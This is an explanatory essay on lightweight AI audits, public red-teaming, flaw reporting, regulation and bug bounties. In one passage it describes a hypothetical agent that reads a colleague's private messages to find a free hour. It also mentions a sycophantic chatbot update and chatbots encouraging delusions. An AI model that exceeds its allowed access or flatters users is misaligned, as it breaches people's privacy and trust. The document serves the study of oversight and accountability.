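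Treating complaints as leads works only if someone has the job of checking them; otherwise the complaints are just ignored. Suppose one lead in 20 is real and each takes half an hour to check. A developer would then spend an average of ten hours to find each real fault, which is worthwhile if the fault affects thousands of people.

Organisers can also help users meet the criteria. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, none of which gave a crowd of testers both open-ended instructions and greater resources. They suggest that this combination could lead testers to explore more kinds of risk, because they would have less reason to concentrate on quick successes. Experts would still need to assess some of the results.

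### Can a clean audit give false reassurance?

A company could use a clean lightweight audit to avoid a more demanding evaluation. It might announce that hundreds of ordinary users found nothing dangerous, although none had the skill or access to find the danger. CSET warns that red-teamers whose tools and methods don't match the real threat can leave an organisation with "a false sense of security".

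Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 100. An audit of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of finding no failures. If the company commissions five such audits, the chance that at least one is clean is about 90%, and the company can publish only that one. The public would then get the wrong impression even if every auditor were competent and honest. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. For small audits, these terms could simply require the company to announce each audit before it starts and publish all the results.

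A sensible rule is that a lightweight audit may raise a concern but not satisfy a formal requirement. If a company's safety policy requires specialists to test a model for biological misuse, user conversations that reveal no problems should not count as that test, however many there are. But a reproducible failure in even one conversation could be a reason to reopen the evaluation, because it proves that a fault exists.

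Competitors could exploit the rule by raising weak concerns to delay a release. A concern should therefore trigger a check proportionate to its evidence and severity, not an automatic halt. The rule also has no effect where there is no formal requirement. A school choosing a chatbot for spelling practice may have no formal evaluation to wait for, and a clean audit is more useful than no audit.

The rule would be too strict if it prevented organisations from using lightweight audits to choose between models. The housing agency wanted to know which of two chatbots handles its tenants' questions better, and a formal evaluation of hacking or biological risks wouldn't tell it that. If both models already meet the formal requirements, the agency's comparison can reasonably settle the choice.

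The hardest case is a comparative requirement, such as a rule that an update must be no more than five percentage points worse than the previous version. A lightweight audit could show that an update meets this requirement if the organisation fixed the questions, grading rules and margin in advance, and the audit was large enough. Finding no clear difference would not be enough. If both versions scored 85% on separate samples of 100 questions, the update could still be almost 10 points worse. Even with identical scores, ruling out a drop of more than five points would take about 400 questions per version, though asking both versions the same questions would usually reduce that number.

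## Who should test what, and how should findings travel?

A rule that lightweight audits may raise concerns about a model but not clear it for release does not settle when ordinary users should start testing or who has to respond to what they find. Researchers, developers and the organisers of public exercises disagree about both questions.

### Specialists before release, users afterwards

The simplest arrangement has specialists decide whether a model is ready for release and relies on users to notice failures afterward. The leading developers and government institutes work roughly this way today. Specialists can find out before release whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Users can't test for this safely, but together they try millions of things that no test team would think of.

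Outside researchers have also found many faults in released systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list examples, including weaknesses in less widely used languages and in image generators. They consider outside testing of deployed systems essential, whatever the developer has done before release.

The main objection is that users suffer the harm before anyone detects it. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and in one out of 10,000 it encourages someone to stop taking necessary medication. That is 1,000 harmful conversations a day, or 5,000 if the developer takes five days to withdraw the model. If 2,000 volunteers had each held ten conversations with it before release, there would have been an 86% chance of at least one such failure. This assumes the volunteers talked about the same things as real users, and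 they would still have had to recognise the failure.

A developer can get similar protection by releasing an update to a small share of users first, but only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update this way, but relied partly on users' ratings, which can favour flattery.

### Should the public test before release too?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that most evaluation concerns a model's immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive. They want evaluators to also study what happens when people act on the answers and change their habits. For example, a benchmark can show whether a tutoring chatbot solves equations, but not whether pupils who use it for a term stop trying to solve equations themselves.

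They propose that public red-teaming and field testing inform each other. Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot for patients recovering at home after surgery. Red-teamers discover that it reassures people who describe signs of infection vaguely. The hospital then asks 300 volunteers to use the chatbot for two weeks and records how often they describe symptoms vaguely and what they do after reading the reply. The red-teamers have shown that the failure is possible, and the field test shows whether it is likely to matter. The hospital can use both results to decide whether to launch.

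Schwartz and colleagues would involve the people affected even earlier, in defining the problem, setting goals and estimating what might happen without the evaluation. They suggest setting up testing hubs staffed by experts from universities, industry and civil society. Organisations would bring questions to the hubs, and members of the public would enrol as testers.

Kennedy and colleagues add that developers' own red teams tend to favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might choose. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had involved users in audits. One noted that users who are free to discuss a product, instead of just looking for mistakes, may decide that it shouldn't exist. A company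 can act on that objection much more easily before launch than after.

Some evidence suggests that non-experts judge risks sensibly. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to evaluate 13 scenarios in which governments used algorithms to help make decisions. Participants rated risks in line with experts' assessments of severity and applied their values consistently while taking account of each situation. However, those who recognised bias did not reliably prioritise it for redesign. The study also doesn't show that participants would find faults by using a working system, because they only judged scenarios.

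The best argument against public testing before release is that it costs too much and takes too long. If a developer updates its chatbot every month, a four-week field test of one version will end just as the next is released. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people see this kind of work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and they warn that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal a system's effects on society.

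The argument about time is convincing for routine updates but much weaker for a new kind of product, such as a companion chatbot for teenagers, where a month's delay is small compared with the possible harm. Developers may also worry about leaks and misuse if the public gets an unreleased model. But public testers don't need the unfiltered version that specialists use, because they are testing the product as customers will get it.

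### Audits need someone who must act

Testing at any stage achieves little if nobody acts on the results. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. It found that only some audits led to consequences for the people responsible for a system. Academic studies often ended with a publication and rarely demanded specific changes. Among studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts.

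The audits with the clearest results usually had legal power or a specific demand behind them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The American standards agency NIST has published an influential framework for managing AI risks but cannot make anyone follow it. Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges, helped overturn an algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams and another that sorted visa applications. But critics said a consultancy's audit of HireVue, a hiring software company, was too general to support any particular demand.

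Birhane and colleagues conclude that whether an audit leads to change depends more on whether auditors name a specific system, say what should change, and tell people who can change it than on the audit's timing or the auditor's relationship with the company. Auditors hired by a company can start before release, but they may be unable to persuade its managers or publish their findings. Outside auditors can publish, but the company can ignore them.

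*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes this to mean that auditors need to explain how and why they are assessing a system, and what they hope to achieve. It also repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so.

This evidence is limited because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent examples from outside universities. Consultants and commercial law firms often keep the effects of their work private, and successful campaigns are easier to find than failed ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Foxglove's success came from its legal methods and how much from its choice of strong cases.

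Timing also matters to the people harmed, even if it doesn't determine whether an organisation eventually responds. The British government abandoned the exam algorithm only after pupils had received their grades. Developers can also act without a legal duty to do so. AISI can't compel them, but it has still found vulnerabilities that they could fix before release.

Still, Birhane and colleagues' point applies to both other arrangements, since a public exercise before release and a specialist's evaluation are both of little use if the launch date is already fixed. The most reasonable duty for a company would be to check credible findings by a deadline and explain its decisions. A duty to accept every finding would give careless testers, or the company's competitors, too much power.

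### Which arrangement suits which risk?

The best way to divide testing depends on who can see the failure and whether it is acceptable to wait for users to find it. The division below is a judgement based on those two considerations, and no official body has adopted it.

| Risk | Who can best detect it | When | Who should confirm it | Best-supported arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Specialists with an unfiltered model | Before release and after major updates | A second specialist team | Specialists control the release gate |
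| Agents acting without authorisation | Specialists using contained environments; later, customers who monitor the agent | Before release and throughout use | An evaluator who has the agent's full logs | Specialists first, with users reporting later incidents |
| Bias across languages and groups | Speakers of the languages and members of the groups | Before release and after updates | Separate graders with the same background, using matched tests | The public takes part before release |
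| Emotional harm over long use | Users, their families, and researchers who follow them over time | In trials before wide release, then continuously | Clinicians and researchers with a comparison group | The public takes part before release, and monitoring continues |
| Faults in a particular product | Its users and the organisation that bought it | Before adoption and throughout use | The product's maker, then the model's developer if necessary | Users report faults, and the maker has to respond |

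Unauthorised actions are harder for users to notice than bad answers. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a meeting may see only the calendar entry, and not that the agent read a colleague's private messages to find a free hour. Customers can detect this if they keep logs of the agent's actions, but probably not from the results alone.

Users with the relevant background can spot bias more easily, but companies struggle to find them. One team in Deng and colleagues' study wanted Japanese and Korean users to judge possibly offensive labels for the sea between their countries, whose name is in dispute. The team had difficulty recruiting these users because the company was based in the United States and had few Asian employees. Another team struggled with the number of possible combinations of users' identities. For example, six languages, four age groups and two genders make 48 combinations,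 and running 30 tests for each would require 1,440 tests. Organisers will usually have to start with the groups most likely to suffer serious harm.

Emotional harm may not be visible in any single conversation. A companion chatbot can be kind every evening while its user gradually stops seeing friends. A randomised field trial could reveal this. Suppose 10% of people become lonelier over a month without the chatbot and 15% do with it. The trial would need about 1,400 volunteers, half of them given the chatbot, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A month-long trial would still miss harm that takes a year to develop, so monitoring has to continue after release.

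The company that makes a product should investigate faults in it first, because the company's own instructions or filters may be the cause. If the same fault occurs in the underlying model without those instructions or filters, the model's developer should take over.

### What do laws and pledges give outside testers?

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is optional, and developers can show that they comply in other ways. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding access to models or recalling them.

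The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. It must also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's life. The developer decides when to run these, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. The lighter-touch evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standards for model evaluation.

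After release, the developer has to monitor the model and take account of serious incidents. If either of these or the lighter tests reveal a problem, it must broaden or deepen its assessment, or repeat the full process. User findings therefore have an indirect but formal role, because the code's examples of monitoring include user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* says that the final text reflects many of the company's suggestions about such programmes. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations, so it benefits from the result.

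Users have a weaker role before release. In the code's introductory principles, developers recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and other groups in understanding a model's effects. This wording would support a public exercise but does not clearly require one.

The code is stricter about using specialists. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers must have independent external evaluators test their models unless the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole if qualified evaluators are scarce.

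The safety chapter covers models, not the applications built on them, so most products that people use every day fall outside it. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If a small firm builds a homework chatbot on someone else's model and gives it bad instructions, the chapter doesn't require the firm to investigate a parent's complaint.

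California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, gives the public a narrow reporting role. It directs the state's emergency services office to create a channel for developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A user who gets poor debt advice from a chatbot in Spanish would have to report it elsewhere.

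Voluntary pledges have mostly concerned testing by specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company), and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could notice problems during training that a tester who arrives just before release would miss. How much they can achieve will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their advice.

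Britain's testing also remains voluntary, as the access dispute of 2026 showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for British evaluation firms, and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. This would help a government department or company find a competent specialist, but not help users get their findings investigated.

### From a user's complaint to a new formal test

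Suppose a local authority uses a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits. A Somali speaker asks how long she has to appeal against a decision, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that the deadline has passed.

Her flaw report should include the exact messages, the date, the language and the correct deadline. It should also explain that the error might lead someone to give up an appeal they could have won. If she asked the question more than once, she should include any correct answers too. She doesn't need to know why the chatbot failed.

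Someone then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should investigate it. A family can lose its home because of a wrong deadline, so this report deserves an immediate check even if nobody else has complained. Counting complaints would be misleading, because few claimants may use Somali and some of those affected will have believed the answer. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that a lone auditor who disagrees with everyone else may have noticed a problem the others missed.

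The chatbot's supplier then tries to replicate the failure. It asks 50 new versions of the question in Somali and 50 in English. A Somali-speaking benefits adviser checks the answers and finds six wrong in Somali and none in English. If language made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The supplier repeats the Somali questions without its own instructions to the model. If the errors disappear, those instructions are probably the cause. If they continue, the supplier should also report the problem to the model's developer.

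The authority can protect claimants by sending all deadline questions in Somali to its staff while the supplier works on a permanent repair, such as making the chatbot take deadlines from a checked list.

The supplier should test the repair on new questions, because it may have adjusted the chatbot until it passed the old ones. If the repair had made no difference, 50 new tests would all pass only about 0.2% of the time. Fifty passes are therefore strong evidence of improvement, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. For an error this serious, the authority should ask for several hundred tests before it stops sending the questions to staff.

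Finally, the supplier adds the questions to the tests that every future version must pass. If the fault came from the underlying model, its developer should do the same, with questions about deadlines in many languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that Singapore's exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks, and OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o failure. Developers should keep some of the new questions out of training and routine development. Otherwise a model may learn the answers and still make the same mistake elsewhere.

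### Why user findings stall inside companies

The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study wanted users' help, partly because their own teams lacked the necessary languages and experience. Five also wanted quotations from users to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. One said business owners responded much better to users' bad experiences than to a data scientist's graphs.

All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to get user findings accepted. One had a complicated account of how a product affected people, but the developers wanted to know what percentage of users thought its recommendations were bad, and a product manager called the account "distracting and counterproductive". The practitioner's company also wanted large-scale evidence before it would approve studies with new groups, but no such evidence existed because the company had never thought of those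 people as users.

Eight practitioners also said their employers would realistically give priority to reports from certain groups. One compared a group of researchers at a major American institute with a lone user at a community college, and said the business team would have to deal with the researchers first because of their "yelling power". A company could reduce this effect by hiding the reporter's name and institution from the people who decide how urgent a report is, although it would still need contact details for questions.

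Six practitioners raised the risk of bad publicity. In one case, users looked for the worst output they could get and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company. Users have reason to do this if they expect the company to ignore a private report.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from software security, where researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. This gives the company time to make the repair, and the researcher can still apply pressure if it does nothing. The deadline for an AI flaw should depend on the harm. A company may need months to reduce a subtle bias in a model, but it can warn people about incorrect medical advice the same day.

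All 12 practitioners worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and all already cared about these problems. Companies with no such employees may be even less receptive. The interviews also took place before chatbots became common, so they are better evidence of how organisations resist user findings than of the tools those organisations have today.

### Can researchers report a flaw without losing access?

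Some testers may break a company's rules just by running their tests. Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. A suspended researcher also loses access for their other work on that model, so even a small risk of suspension can discourage testing.

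Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions among themselves and with other researchers, that some researchers choose safer topics over more important ones or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They say companies' special access programmes help some people, but they also report a strong impression that applicants who know someone at the company do better. These accounts explain how the rules can discourage research, but they do not show how many studies the rules prevented.

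Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. For example, a university could approve a researcher's plan and register the account, so that the company would contact the university before blocking the account. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it suspends during research.

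Criminals could abuse these protections by calling themselves researchers. Approval by a university or non-profit reduces that risk. The legal protection would apply only to people who follow the disclosure rules, and no company can exempt a tester from criminal law. Independent testers may have no university to vouch for them, so the right of appeal would matter more to people who do lightweight audits.

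Longpre and colleagues described companies' terms as of March 2024, so testers should read the current ones. Many lightweight audits carry little risk of breaking those terms because they involve ordinary use, such as asking a bank's chatbot about debt in five languages. Testing whether a model will give instructions for a weapon usually isn't ordinary use.

### Rewards and the cost of false reports

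Rewards can bring in more testers, but companies have to decide what to pay for. One team in Deng and colleagues' study considered paying for good feedback but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good". OpenAI held a contest for feedback on problematic answers soon after it launched ChatGPT. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against helping people make certain weapons. Such programmes suit expert red-teamers but offer nothing to ordinary users who find other kinds of problems, such as a tenant who discovers that a chatbot gives the wrong eviction advice in Polish.

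Rewards also attract false reports. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that many other products depend on. The project paid people who reported genuine security flaws, and it began to receive reports written by language models that convincingly described flaws that didn't exist. A developer had to investigate each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. The project ended its rewards in January 2026.

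Suppose a correct report earns $500 and a careless one has a 1% chance of being right, so that sending a careless report earns $5 on average. Few people would spend an hour writing one for that. If a language model can write one in a minute, sending hundreds becomes worthwhile, and developers still need an hour to check each one.

A refundable deposit would discourage careless reports. If careless reporters lost $10 for each wrong report, they would lose almost $5 per report on average. But a deposit would also discourage poorer users and anyone who wasn't sure they were right. It is more suitable for a programme that pays experts than for a complaint form.

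Machine-written reports can be useful. Later in 2025, Stenberg credited researchers using AI tools with finding dozens of real bugs in curl. The developers could use these researchers' findings, whereas the careless reporters had left all the checking to the project. An AI company could likewise accept reports from automated auditors as long as a person has read the transcript and repeated the test.

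The comparison with curl fails in several ways. An experienced programmer can usually determine whether a reported security flaw in curl is real by examining the code. A chatbot's failures are often intermittent, so one failed attempt to reproduce a problem is only weak evidence against the report. People may also agree on what a chatbot wrote but disagree about whether it was harmful.

In other respects, AI companies have an easier task. If a report includes the full conversation, software can replay it 100 times and a judge model can pick out the worst answers for a person to read. This won't work for every report, especially if the failure depended on the user's history or an outside website, but it should make many false reports much easier to reject. The largest AI companies can also afford more staff than a small open-source project.

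Duplicate reports can be more useful for chatbot failures than for software bugs. Once curl's developers know about a bug, another report of it usually wastes their time. But if fifty people independently report that a chatbot has encouraged their delusions, their reports are evidence of how widespread the failure is and whom it affects, so the company should group the reports together and keep them all.

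Curl also loses less by ending rewards than an AI company would by closing a complaints channel, because programmers who want to improve curl can still send reports. Many people who report a chatbot's failure are describing harm that happened to them and never wanted a reward. If a company ignores all reports because some are worthless, it loses its best source of information about failures that its own tests missed.
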